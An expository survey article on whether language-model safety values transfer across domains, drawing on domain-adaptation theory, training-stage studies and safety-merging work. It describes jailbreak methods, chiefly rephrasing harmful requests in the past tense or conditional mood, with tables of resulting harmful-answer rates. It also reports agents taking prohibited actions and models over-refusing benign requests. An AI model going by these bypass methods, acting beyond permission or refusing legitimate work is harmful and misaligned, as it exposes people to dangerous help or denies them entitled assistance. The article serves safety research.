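# Do values transfer like a subject domain? Domain adaptation and the conduct of language models

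## Domains, safety training and the question of transfer

Machine learning models often perform worse on kinds of data they weren't trained on. For example, programs that parsed newspaper sentences well did poorly on tweets. Researchers in domain adaptation develop methods to close that gap and study when it can be closed at all. Safety training for language models, the programs behind chat assistants, depends on the same kind of transfer. Developers train a model on a limited set of examples of good conduct and hope it will behave well in every later conversation.

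Training on legal text shows how domain adaptation ordinarily works. In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took ModernBERT, a model that classifies and searches text but does not chat, and trained it further on 8.3 million US court opinions. Its score at sorting opinions into 14 areas of law rose from 65.3 to 67.5, and its average over four legal tasks rose from 53.1 to 55.1. A larger version also became better at filling in missing American legal terms and worse at filling in terms from the European Court of Human Rights, as one would expect after training on American opinions.

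Developers who train a chat model to decline harmful requests expect it to be harmless when the subject is law or chemistry, when the user writes in Yoruba, and when the model is sending emails on somebody's behalf, even if the safety examples covered none of these cases. Why should a value transfer so much more widely than a subject domain does?

### Domain and task

Textbooks distinguish a domain from a task. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (Ramponi and Plank, 2020) defines a domain as a pair {𝒳, P(X)}, where 𝒳 is the space of possible inputs and P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs. A task specifies what the output should be, and is defined as a pair {𝒴, P(Y|X)}, where 𝒴 is the set of possible answers and P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the input.

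Suppose a company trains a program on book reviews to tell pleased customers from angry ones, then uses it on kettle reviews. Book reviews are the source domain, which supplies the training data, and kettle reviews are the target domain, where the program has to work. The task is the same in both domains, but the words differ, and so does P(X), the distribution of inputs. This is called covariate shift, and Ramponi and Plank treat it as the standard case of domain adaptation.

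Transfer is harder when the correct label also changes between domains. Zhuang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning*, point out that a word can be positive in one domain and negative in another. "Small" is praise for a phone but a complaint about a hotel room. This is concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), and more practice with the new vocabulary will not fix it by itself. Earlier learning can even interfere with later learning, which is called negative transfer. Their example is a Spanish speaker whose Spanish gets in the way of learning French.

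Researchers use these terms less consistently than the formal definitions suggest. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) counts the possible outputs as part of the domain. Ramponi and Plank complain that language researchers use "domain" for topic, style, genre and register alike, and they describe moving between languages as an extreme case of adaptation. In the loose sense, a domain is just a kind of input with its own distribution, so legal text and Yoruba text are both domains.

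In safety training, the inputs are requests and their context, and the outputs are what the model writes or does. A request for help with poisoning a neighbour deserves the same response in every language, so a move from English to Yoruba is covariate shift. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller may deserve a plain answer inside a hospital's pharmacy software but a careful one when an anonymous, distressed user asks it. If the model sees only the question, the right response can therefore differ for the same input.

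### Where subject knowledge goes in

Developers build a language model in stages. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers released the data for every stage. As Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*, the first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining then uses 100 billion tokens chosen to improve the model's coding, mathematics and general knowledge. A third stage teaches it to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet a good assistant.

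Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference training, it is trained on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

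A language model gains subject knowledge mostly in the early stages of training, and that knowledge roughly matches the subjects of its training text. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested this on RoBERTa, a model already pretrained on 160 gigabytes of English. They continued its pretraining on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews, then measured it on two classification tasks from each domain. Continued pretraining on computer science papers raised its score from 63.0 to 75.4 on a task that involved identifying why one computer science paper cites another.

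More text of any kind might have done that, so they also trained each model on text from the wrong domain. In detecting partisan news, training on news raised the score from 86.6 to 88.2, while training on computer science papers lowered it to 76.4. Text from the wrong domain usually lowered scores, though it slightly improved results on the citation task. Training on the right domain tended to help more when its vocabulary differed more from that of RoBERTa's original training text.

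The later stages of training can also teach a subject. In *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on about 520 billion tokens of legal text, then on legal instructions, then on pairs of better and worse legal answers. People tend to associate preference training, the last of these stages, with values, but here it was used to teach law, so a stage of training is not tied to one kind of content.

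Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, argue that midtraining works as a bridge. Fine-tuning on a distant domain changes the model's weights in ways that conflict with what it learned in pretraining, and a model that starts nearer the target needs smaller changes. In slides for the ICML conference, they write that most frontier models now have a midtraining phase.

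The researchers trained small models, with 70 million to a billion parameters, on web text, mixed in specialised data partway through, and fine-tuned the models at the end. They measured loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. Mixing in code cut the largest model's loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888. Mixing in mathematics, instructions or general knowledge left that loss at about 2.17.

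They could also predict which mixtures would help. Let prox(A, B) measure how similar two datasets are in how often each token occurs. The advantage of a midtraining mixture M for a target T is then

PA(M→T) = prox(M, T) − prox(web text, T).

For the smallest models, this crude count correlated at 0.87 with the improvement. Keeping general text in the mixture also mattered, because midtraining on code alone made the 160-million-parameter model forget more than having no specialised stage. After fine-tuning on Python, that model had a loss on web text of 5.25 with no specialised stage, 5.08 when a fifth of the midtraining data was code, and 5.37 when all of it was.

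This is a clear account of how a subject spreads, at least in small models, but the equivalent for honesty is much less clear. Counting tokens can show that a dataset is close to Python, but no similar count measures how close a dataset is to honesty.

### Where values go in

Developers usually teach a model values late in training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Olmo 3 fine-tuning mixture contains 2.15 million conversations, of which 150,000, or about 7%, are safety examples. The preference pairs also include safety examples. The RL prompts that Ettinger and colleagues list fall under mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no category for safety, so any harmlessness the model shows while solving equations during RL has to come from another source.

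In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tried to find out when a model's values form. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at many points during post-training, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral. Most of the change happened during fine-tuning, and it happened quickly. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of the run. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, barely moved towards neutrality and drifted towards support. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, but training on them also changed the opinions the model expressed.

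Preference training on two popular datasets then changed little, though one method moved support for climate action by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect to the data, in which the better and worse answers in each pair mostly took the same stance. When they built pairs whose answers took opposing stances, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 in a model that already leaned that way. PPO, which penalises straying from the fine-tuned model, still had almost no effect.

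Two limits matter for anyone who wants to extend this to safety. A "value" in this study is an opinion on a public question, and a model could hold any of those opinions and be perfectly harmless. And the study leaves out pretraining, where other researchers have found a good deal going on:

- Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, roughly 1% of the training text, and the share of bad choices in their test scenarios fell from 45% to 9%. On questions for which they had written no matching documents it fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the benefit survived post-training, and adding the documents only during midtraining captured most of it.
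- Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked at reward models, which score answers during RL. Those built on Llama favoured words to do with agency and those built on Gemma words to do with communion, even with identical preference data.
- *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all seven base models it examined already separated five kinds of moral language internally. The bar was low, only a little above chance in the weakest cases it admits, but post-training rearranged these distinctions and did not introduce them.

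So "values go in at fine-tuning" describes when developers usually add the examples, but it is a poor guide to where a model's leanings come from.

### Harmlessness, honesty and refusal

Three words need keeping apart, because studies often measure one and discuss another.

Harmlessness is the tendency not to cause or assist serious harm. A model can show it without refusing a request. For example, when a user asks which cleaning products to combine for a stubborn stain, the model can warn that mixing two of them produces poisonous gas.

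Honesty is the tendency not to mislead or assert what one represents as false. It differs from accuracy. A model that gives an outdated population for Lagos because its training text was outdated is wrong but not dishonest. If a model internally represents one figure as correct but gives another because the user seems to want it, the model is dishonest, even if the figure it gives later turns out to be correct.

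Refusal is the observable act of declining a request. Because refusals are easy to count, much of the evidence on harmlessness actually measures refusal. A model that declines to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program prevents no harm, an error called over-refusal. A model can also decline a harmful request in the chat window but still carry it out with its tools.

### Two accounts of a value

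On one account, a value in a language model is learned behaviour like any other, and how far it extends depends on the data that taught it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring this directly, again for opinions. They trained models on survey questions that divide two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, and varied the share of answers from each side. On reworded versions of the trained questions, the models leaned towards the majority side by more than its share of the data. They leaned the same way, but less, on questions left out of training, and making the mixture more lopsided than about 70 to 30 added little.

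On the other account, a value is a disposition, or a standing tendency to act, notice and reason in certain ways when circumstances call for it. Dispositions aren't tied to a subject, so an honest accountant does not have to relearn honesty to sell a used car. The same experiments also give this account some support. When Liu, Xu and colleagues used their opinionated models to train smaller ones on ordinary tasks, the smaller models picked up the leanings even though the data contained no opinion questions. That is hard to explain if a value is only a stock of answers to particular questions.

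Some results fit both accounts. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a model midtrained on text about compassion for animals and fine-tuned copies of it on different subjects. General helpfulness data lowered its compassion score from 60.2% to 35.7%, while coding data left it at 65.2%, not reliably different from the starting score. Defenders of the first account can argue that helpfulness data overwrites compassion because it resembles the conversations in which compassion shows. Defenders of the second can reply that compassion survived fine-tuning on coding, and that the gap between the two copies also appeared in other languages, although all the fine-tuning was in English. The main scores come from 30 English questions and a single AI judge, so neither side should rely on them too heavily.

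The two accounts differ most clearly in how they interpret a failure. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in English but grants it in Yoruba. On the first account, the model's harmlessness did not extend beyond its training data, and the obvious remedy is to add Yoruba examples. On the second, either the model never had the value and had only a habit of refusing certain English sentences, or it had the value but did not recognise what was being asked in Yoruba. Distinguishing these two possibilities requires first finding out whether the model understood the request.

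## The domain-adaptation account and what it predicts

If a value is learned behaviour like any other, the theory of domain adaptation should describe how far it transfers. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved the theory's best-known result, an upper limit on a program's error in a new domain. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from many people's email and then has to work for a new user. People mostly agree on what counts as spam, but each receives a different mix of mail.

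The result covers programs that sort inputs into two classes. A chat model does much more, but one can treat "refuse" and "answer" as the two classes and ask how often the model picks the wrong one.

### The bound

Let h be a rule for deciding which requests to refuse, and let H be the set of all rules the program could have learned. The source error ε_S(h) is how often h makes a mistake on the kind of requests used in training. The target error ε_T(h) is how often it makes a mistake on the requests it meets later. Then

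ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

Source error is the easy part, because developers can measure it on examples they held back from training.

The middle term is half the HΔH-divergence, which measures the distance between the domains. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of source requests and some fraction of target requests. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two fractions across all pairs of rules, so it ranges from 0 to 2. For example, if two rules disagree on 2% of English requests and 40% of Yoruba requests, the divergence between English and Yoruba is at least 0.76.

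The last term, λ, is the lowest total error (source plus target) that any single rule in H can achieve. When λ is large, no rule in H has low error on both domains, so a low source error does not guarantee a low target error.

The proof is short. Let h* be the rule with the lowest total error.

1. On the target, h can only be wrong where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree.
2. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source.
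3. On the source, they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, half the divergence, and the two errors of h*, which sum to λ.

Two domains can look very different and still be close by this measure. Suppose the training requests are all in lower case and the later requests are the same ones in capitals. The L1 distance, an older measure that counts every difference between two distributions, would be at its maximum. But if every rule in H ignores case, no pair of rules disagrees more on one set than on the other, so the divergence is zero. Ben-David and colleagues rejected the L1 distance partly because it counts differences that are irrelevant to the rules in H, and partly because nobody can estimate it reliably from a finite sample.

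Large neural networks aren't guaranteed to ignore capitals. If H contains two rules that agree on every lower-case request and disagree on every request in capitals, the divergence is 2 and the ceiling is above 100%. The more flexible the program, the more such pairs H contains. For a large language model, the formula is therefore more useful for reasoning about failures than for calculating them.

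Even simple programs run into this problem. The full theorem has an extra term for the error in estimating the divergence from samples. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon reviews, using a classifier with 1,600 word features and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews from each domain, the extra term alone is nearly 10, though an error rate cannot exceed 1. They acknowledged this and used the experiment to check the relationships in the theory, not its numbers, and the results supported them. They trained a second classifier to tell reviews of clothing, the target, from reviews of other products, and used its success as a rough measure of distance. The sentiment classifier made more mistakes on clothing when the source was more distant.

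They could not measure λ in the same way, because that requires labelled examples from the target, and with enough of those adaptation would be unnecessary. They assumed λ was small, reasoning that a classifier that counts positive and negative words should work for any product. The equivalent assumption for harmlessness is that one learnable rule about harm works for every subject, language and setting.

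### A ceiling of 7% and a failure rate of 57%

Suppose a model wrongly answers 1% of harmful requests in the wording it was trained on. Suppose also that the divergence between those requests and a reworded set is 0.1, and that λ is 0.01. The ceiling on the model's failure rate for reworded requests is then

0.01 + ½ × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.07, or 7%.

Now suppose the model answers 57% of the reworded requests, a rate researchers have measured after putting harmful requests into the past tense. The theorem still holds, so at least one of the assumed numbers must be wrong. If the source error is 1%, half the divergence plus λ must be at least 0.56. If λ is 0.01, as assumed, the divergence is at least 1.10, eleven times the assumed value. If instead the divergence is 0.1, as assumed, λ is at least 0.51.

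The second option is hard to believe. It would mean that the network could learn no rule for reliably refusing harmful requests in both wordings, but "refuse harmful requests however the user phrases them" seems to be such a rule.

The rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests phrased like the ones in training" illustrate a large divergence. They agree on nearly every training example but disagree on most of the reworded requests, so training does little to favor the first rule over the second.

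The bound is uninformative once half the divergence and λ add up to 0.99, because the ceiling is then 100% and any failure rate is compatible with it. This is a serious weakness in the domain-adaptation account, since its defenders can explain every failure afterwards by saying that the domains must have been further apart than they looked. Testing the account requires measuring, or at least ranking, the distances before seeing the results. The bound also limits only average error, so it offers little protection against a user who can keep rewording a request until one version works.

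### When the right answer changes

Covariate shift and concept shift affect different terms of the bound. Under covariate shift, the right answer stays the same, as when a harmful request arrives in Yoruba instead of English. One rule can be right in both languages, so λ can be small, and the risk comes from the divergence term.

Under concept shift, the same input can need different answers in the source and target domains. Any single rule then gets at least one of them wrong, so λ grows. Unlabelled target data cannot reveal this problem. For example, a thousand payment requests from a new company show how its staff write, but not which payments the company allows.

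*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests AI agents on pairs of cases. In one pair, an accounts supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice in the company's records lowers it to 50,000. In one version the notice is already in force, so the agent should decline, and in the other it takes effect later, so the agent should pay. In 115 of the 155 pairs that require the agent to look something up, the user's messages are the same in both versions, character for character.

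This counts as concept shift only if the program sees just the supervisor's message, because then the right answer changes while the input stays the same. If the program also reads the notice, the inputs differ and one rule covers both cases.

Recent models mostly do act according to whether they have permission. In a controlled version with 28 tasks and six models, where only the permission facts changed, the agents completed 89.5% of authorised tasks and took the prohibited action in 3.8% of unauthorised ones. When Zhao and Lin hid the deciding records in 27 matched tasks, agents took the restricted action 10.3% of the time, against 3.5% when the records showed that they lacked permission. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 errors with hidden records, so this may be a weakness with particular kinds of rule, such as running totals and individual consent, more than a general one.

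Making a model more cautious in every case doesn't solve concept shift, because it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the main benchmark, GPT 6 Astra took prohibited actions in under 1% of suspicious cases but left 15.8% of legitimate tasks unfinished.

A milder version of the problem arises when different requests share the features a model has learned to react to. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes pairs of harmful and benign prompts on the same topic that differ only in what the user wants. A question about how a poison kills might come from someone planning a murder or from someone worried about a dog. A model that has learned to refuse whenever poison comes up will wrongly refuse the second person, even though the full request shows what they want.

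### Preference training in a new subject

Developers often use preference training to teach harmlessness, so it matters how well its effects carry over to new subjects. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested this for two other qualities, good summaries and helpful answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B to summarise Reddit posts and then had them summarise news articles. In a second test, they trained the models on answers from a forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. A judge model, GPT-5-nano, compared each output with a human-written one, and the win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model won.

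Improvements in summarising transferred poorly from Reddit to news. After DPO on Reddit preferences, Llama won 89.87% of comparisons on Reddit and 58.09% on news, a gap of almost 32 points. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the gap was only 3.79 points, but the model did about equally well on news, at 58.78%. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show a large advantage for reinforcement learning. DPO's gap was larger mainly because it produced a bigger improvement on Reddit that didn't carry over to news.

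Adding examples from the target domain helped, as the theory suggests. Llama won 36.07% of news comparisons after ordinary fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, and 57.31% when the data also included news summaries.

Fine-tuning on news summaries written by a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, brought a bigger improvement, raising the news win rate to 83.37%. A tenth of the summaries worked just as well. Karouzos and colleagues credit the data's relevance to the target domain, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised Llama's win rate on Reddit to 95.70%, far above the 59.57% it reached by training on Reddit summaries. Much of the gain probably came from imitating the larger model's better writing. The drawback was that models trained on this output produced summaries that barely differed in meaning from one attempt to the next.

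On the engineering and cooking questions, the gaps between source and target were close to zero, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that helpfulness is largely unaffected by the change of subject. The scores before training make this less clear. Llama started at 54.59% on engineering and 61.37% on cooking, and after fine-tuning on engineering answers it scored 60.74% and 60.08%. It improved only at engineering, and the gap closed only because cooking had started higher. Olmo showed the opposite pattern, gaining seven points on cooking and less than one on engineering. A small gap between two domains is therefore not enough to show that anything transferred from one to the other, and one also has to look at how the score in each changed.

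The judge may also have missed some of what went wrong. When a user asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a model trained on the engineering forum said that they soak up fat that would otherwise smoke or start a fire in the oven. A cook would probably have talked about the gravy, but the judge counted answers like this as helpful.

### Safety as a separate update

If safety and subject knowledge are separate things to learn, developers might be able to train them apart and combine them afterwards. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, tried this with a method they call MergeAlign. They started with three versions of the same model: the original with weights θ, a medical version with weights θ_d, and the general chat version with weights θ_a. Subtracting the original weights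 from the medical ones gives the changes that medical training made. Subtracting them from the chat version's weights gives the changes that alignment training made. MergeAlign adds both sets of changes to the original:

θ_merged = θ + (θ_d − θ) + (θ_a − θ).

Merging takes no further training, and it worked well with Llama-3-8B. A safety classifier rated 99.67% of the merged medical model's answers to risky prompts as safe. When Thakkar and colleagues instead gave the medical model preference training, the figure was 81.46% when they trained only a small set of added weights and 89.55% when they updated the whole model. The merged model also did slightly better on medical tests than either preference-trained model. Merging worked for finance and code too, but with a mathematics model it damaged both safety and mathematical skill.

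These results don't establish that safety is a separate module that can be added to a model for any subject. The alignment update contains everything that separates the chat version from the original, including the ability to follow instructions, so it doesn't isolate harmlessness. The safety tests also used general prompts. A medical model that refuses to help with a burglary may still explain how to misuse a prescription drug, and Thakkar and colleagues leave domain-specific safety tests for later work.

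*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports much less benefit from a similar merge. Adding a safety update to small models trained on health, law or finance barely changed their harmful-answer rate, which rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points for the two models that had been safe to begin with. The cause seems to be the safety data, which consisted of preferred answers from a well-known dataset, most of them helpful replies rather than refusals. Applied on its own to Gemma-2 2B, the safety update raised the harmful-answer rate from 1.5% to 24.5%.

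In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether every subject needs the same correction. They used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people train for one subject and attach to a larger model. For each of eight subjects, they trained one adapter on the subject alone and another on the subject plus safety data, and took the difference between the two as the correction that subject needed. They compared the corrections by cosine, which is 1 for two changes that point the same way and 0 for two that are unrelated. The average between subjects was 0.028. They write, "What makes a medical adapter safe is not what makes a legal one safe".

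That conclusion may be too strong. Arazzi and colleagues judge the 0.028 against the cosine between an adapter and its own safe version, which averaged 0.207. But that cosine compares two adapters, while the 0.028 compares two corrections. A fairer comparison would use the corrections for two medical adapters trained on different medical data. If those were nearly unrelated as well, we could infer little about medicine and law from the low figure. This is possible because many different changes to a network's weights can produce the same behaviour.

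Two other findings from the same study suggest that something is shared across subjects. Arazzi and colleagues trained a second network to turn unsafe adapters into safe ones, which cut the average harmful-answer rate from about 70% to about 13%. When they tested this network on a subject left out of its training, the harmful-answer rate, as scored by one safety judge, rose by only 0.7 to 6.7 points. They also looked at the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. The repair moved harmful prompts by 36.7 on their scale along this single direction, and benign questions by only 6.1. The weight changes differed by subject, but they had a common effect on how the model processed a harmful request.

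Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) show in *SafeGene* that one safety correction can serve several tasks. For each of five models, they built a single safety adapter and reused it after the model had been fine-tuned on news topics, film reviews, logical inference or yes-or-no questions. For each new task, they used a few examples to adjust only how strongly the adapter acted in each layer. Fine-tuning had raised the harmful-answer rate by 7.7 points on average, and the adapter lowered it by 11.5, with little effect on accuracy. The reduction ranged from 26 points for one small Qwen model to under 3 for Llama-3-8B on one task. However, the four tasks are mostly short classification exercises, which are further from dangerous advice than medicine or chemistry is.

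Together, the merging studies only partly fit the domain-adaptation account. Safety seems to need some adjustment for each subject, as the account would suggest, but a correction developed elsewhere often provides most of that adjustment.

### How much safety does subject training remove?

Developers who specialise a model usually want its conduct to stay the same. *SafeAnchor* (2026) expresses this as a constraint. As a model learns one subject after another, its safety score S must satisfy S(θ_t) ≥ (1 − ε)S(θ_0) after every step t, where ε is a small tolerance. For example, with a starting score of 90% and a tolerance of 5%, the score must not drop below 85.5%.

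Paramkusham's experiments suggest that ordinary subject training comes fairly close to this by itself. Across the two safe models, training on health, law or finance raised the rate of harmful answers to 200 direct requests by an average of 3.3 points. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B after health training. Legal training changed the rate by less than two points.

An earlier version of the study mistakenly reported a collapse in one model's refusals after legal training. The model wrote "I can't" with a curly apostrophe, but the program that counted refusals recognised only straight ones. Correcting this error lowered the measured harmful-answer rate from 70.2% to 10.2%.

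Arazzi and colleagues report worse results than Paramkusham's study. Their subject adapters led to harmful answers on 69.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 1.4% for adapters trained with safety data mixed in. These adapters were trained on base models that had never learned to refuse, so most of that difference is not lost safety. But when they trained subject adapters on chat models, the rate was still 54.14%. Their models were larger than Paramkusham's, and their prompts included requests written to exploit expertise in the subject, which may be where specialised models are weakest. The small average in Paramkusham's study therefore can't be assumed to hold for every model and subject.

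### Three predictions

Strictly speaking, a ceiling predicts very little. It limits how badly a model can do and is silent about how well it will do. To get predictions, one has to add the assumption that failures usually rise and fall with the terms of the bound, as they did for the product reviews. The account then makes three claims that the evidence on values can test:

- Good conduct should weaken with distance from the training examples. A light rewording in English should cause fewer failures than a move to a language that the safety data never covered. It would count against the account if a trivial change of wording broke a model's refusals while a much larger change left them intact, unless someone could show independently that the trivial change was a large one for the model.

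- Examples from the target should repair the failure, and mostly there. If training gives a weight α to target examples and 1 − α to source examples, Ben-David and colleagues show that distance and λ matter only in proportion to 1 − α. For their clothing reviews, they calculated that with more than about 3,130 labelled target examples it is best to ignore the source data altogether, however much of it there is. Someone who thinks of values as dispositions would expect examples to help too, so the telling question is how far the repair spreads. If a few past-tense refusals also fixed failures in Yoruba, the domain-adaptation account would have trouble explaining it.

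- Training on one subject should leave conduct on other subjects mostly alone. This follows less from the bound than from the way subject training normally works, where a model that studies contracts gets better at contracts. A lawyer's assistant built this way might pick up bad habits about contracts from bad contract data, but it shouldn't start giving dangerous medical advice. Broad changes in conduct after narrow training would be the clearest sign that a value is not stored subject by subject.

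## Refusals and the past tense

In 2024 two researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, found that many chat models refused a harmful command but complied when it was rephrased as a question about the past. Such a small change in wording shouldn't have this effect if refusals weaken gradually with distance from the training examples, so the result is hard to explain on that view.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of harm. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each one as a question about the past, in up to 20 wordings. A tested model failed on a request if it gave at least one harmful answer to it.

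With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4o's harmful-answer rate rose from 1% to 88%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0% to 53%. Allowing twenty attempts inflates these rates, but GPT-4o failed on 57% of requests at the first attempt. The researchers told a second judge, Llama-3 70B, to count an answer only if it gave specific harmful details, and its figures were lower. They also tried the future tense. Each cell below gives GPT-4's figure first and Llama-3's second.

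| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% / 1% | 88% / 65% | 61% / 47% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% / 0% | 74% / 47% | 25% / 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% / 0% | 53% / 25% | 5% / 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% / 0% | 27% / 9% | 11% / 6% |

Llama-3 8B did best of the four on the past tense, though it also had an extra instruction to be safe. Putting requests in the future tense worked less well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that the models may treat questions about the past as more innocent than questions about the future.

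How strange a request looks is a poor guide to whether a model will refuse it. The same researchers tried adding strings of characters that they and several colleagues had optimised in earlier work to get past a different model's refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 47% of these requests, but the newer GPT-4o answered only 1%. Although the strings look far stranger than a question about the past, they were a known attack by then, and GPT-4o's developers had probably defended against it.

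### Adding past-tense refusals

Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the models failed because past-tense requests were out of distribution, or unlike the examples in their refusal training. If so, adding past-tense examples to that training should fix the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each followed by the same one-sentence refusal, and tested it on the other 50.

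They also mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. Every mixture had the same number of refusals, while the number of ordinary conversations ranged from about 900 to about 19,300. To measure over-refusal, they used 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Refusals in the mixture | Harmful answers, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
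| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The domain-adaptation account predicts this result. A few hundred examples from the target domain nearly eliminated the failures, even on requests the model had not trained on. But the mixtures that brought failures down to about zero also made the model refuse between 22% and 61% of harmless requests. With the 2% mixture, the model refused far fewer harmless requests but still answered about a quarter of the harmful ones. For comparison, Llama-3 8B refused 19% of harmless requests and answered 27% of harmful ones. The researchers expect that more data would improve the trade-off.

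The account less easily explains where the over-refusals appeared. The harmless test requests were commands, so training on past-tense questions had changed how the model answered requests in a different form. The repair's effects spread beyond its target, but they included a tendency to refuse sensitive topics. Nobody checked how the repaired model handled harmless questions about history, where a crude rule against the past tense would do the most damage.

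The stock refusal may have made this worse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the formulaic statement in a refusal from the rationale, which explains what is wrong with the particular request. The repair data contained only the statement, the same apology repeated 394 times, with nothing to indicate which part of each request was the problem.

### Commands and questions

The 2024 rewordings both turned commands into questions and put them in the past tense. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, separated the two changes. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on a general set of instructions, 1% of which were safety examples. They tested it on the JailbreakBench requests in eight grammatical forms, counting a failure if any of ten answers was harmful.

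When all the safety examples were commands, the model failed on none of the harmful commands, 38% of the present-tense questions and 58% of the past-tense ones. Turning commands into present-tense questions therefore accounted for about two thirds of the increase between commands and past-tense questions. The failure rate for the future tense was 40%, hardly worse than for the present. Conditional wordings had the highest rate, at 85%.

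Training the model to refuse commands helped somewhat with other forms of request. The model failed on 86% of past-tense questions without any safety examples, and on 58% after training on commands. Its failure rate on conditional requests fell only from 90% to 85%.

Klerings and colleagues then put the safety examples into a mixture of forms. Failures fell to 10% for the past tense and 8% for conditionals, but rose from 0% to 23% for plain commands. They suggest the rise occurred because fewer of the safety examples were now commands, while the rest of the training data was still mostly commands that the model should obey. This is roughly what we would expect if a model learns to refuse each grammatical form separately.

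They also looked for the cause in public post-training data. In Olmo 3's data, between 81% and 87% of the user prompts they classified ended in a command, depending on the training stage, and the rest ended in a question. This is some independent evidence that questions are less familiar to these models, which must be true if domain adaptation is to explain such large effects from such small changes.

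Yet the share of commands doesn't predict which models will do badly. All 16 open-weight models in the study failed more often on some other form than on commands. The gap was widest for Apertus 8B, at 71 points, although commands made up only 59% of its fine-tuning prompts. It was narrowest for Tulu-3 70B, at 15 points, where commands made up 73%. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and much else, but forecasting failures from distance will require a better measure than the share of commands. The safety examples for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 were also more evenly split between commands and questions than the rest of their data, but these models still had the weakness.

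A further experiment showed that grammar directly affects refusal. Klerings and colleagues found a feature, or pattern of activity, in Gemma-2 2B that responds to commands. When they artificially strengthened it, the model refused every harmful non-command request it had previously answered. Strengthening random features had this effect only 18% of the time. But strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse roughly half to two thirds of the borderline harmless requests it had answered. Weakening the feature on harmful commands produced harmful answers in only 8% of cases, so the model was also responding to the harm itself.

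### Tests on models from 2025

The weakness persisted in models released after 2024. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own models on 60 prohibited questions, each in about 20 variations. The two Claude models were generally robust, but the past tense was the most effective variation against them. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more consistently vulnerable to it.

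Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three later models on 60 requests about harms familiar in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and homemade guns. They wrote each request in English and Hausa. The English results, as percentages of safe answers, were:

| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
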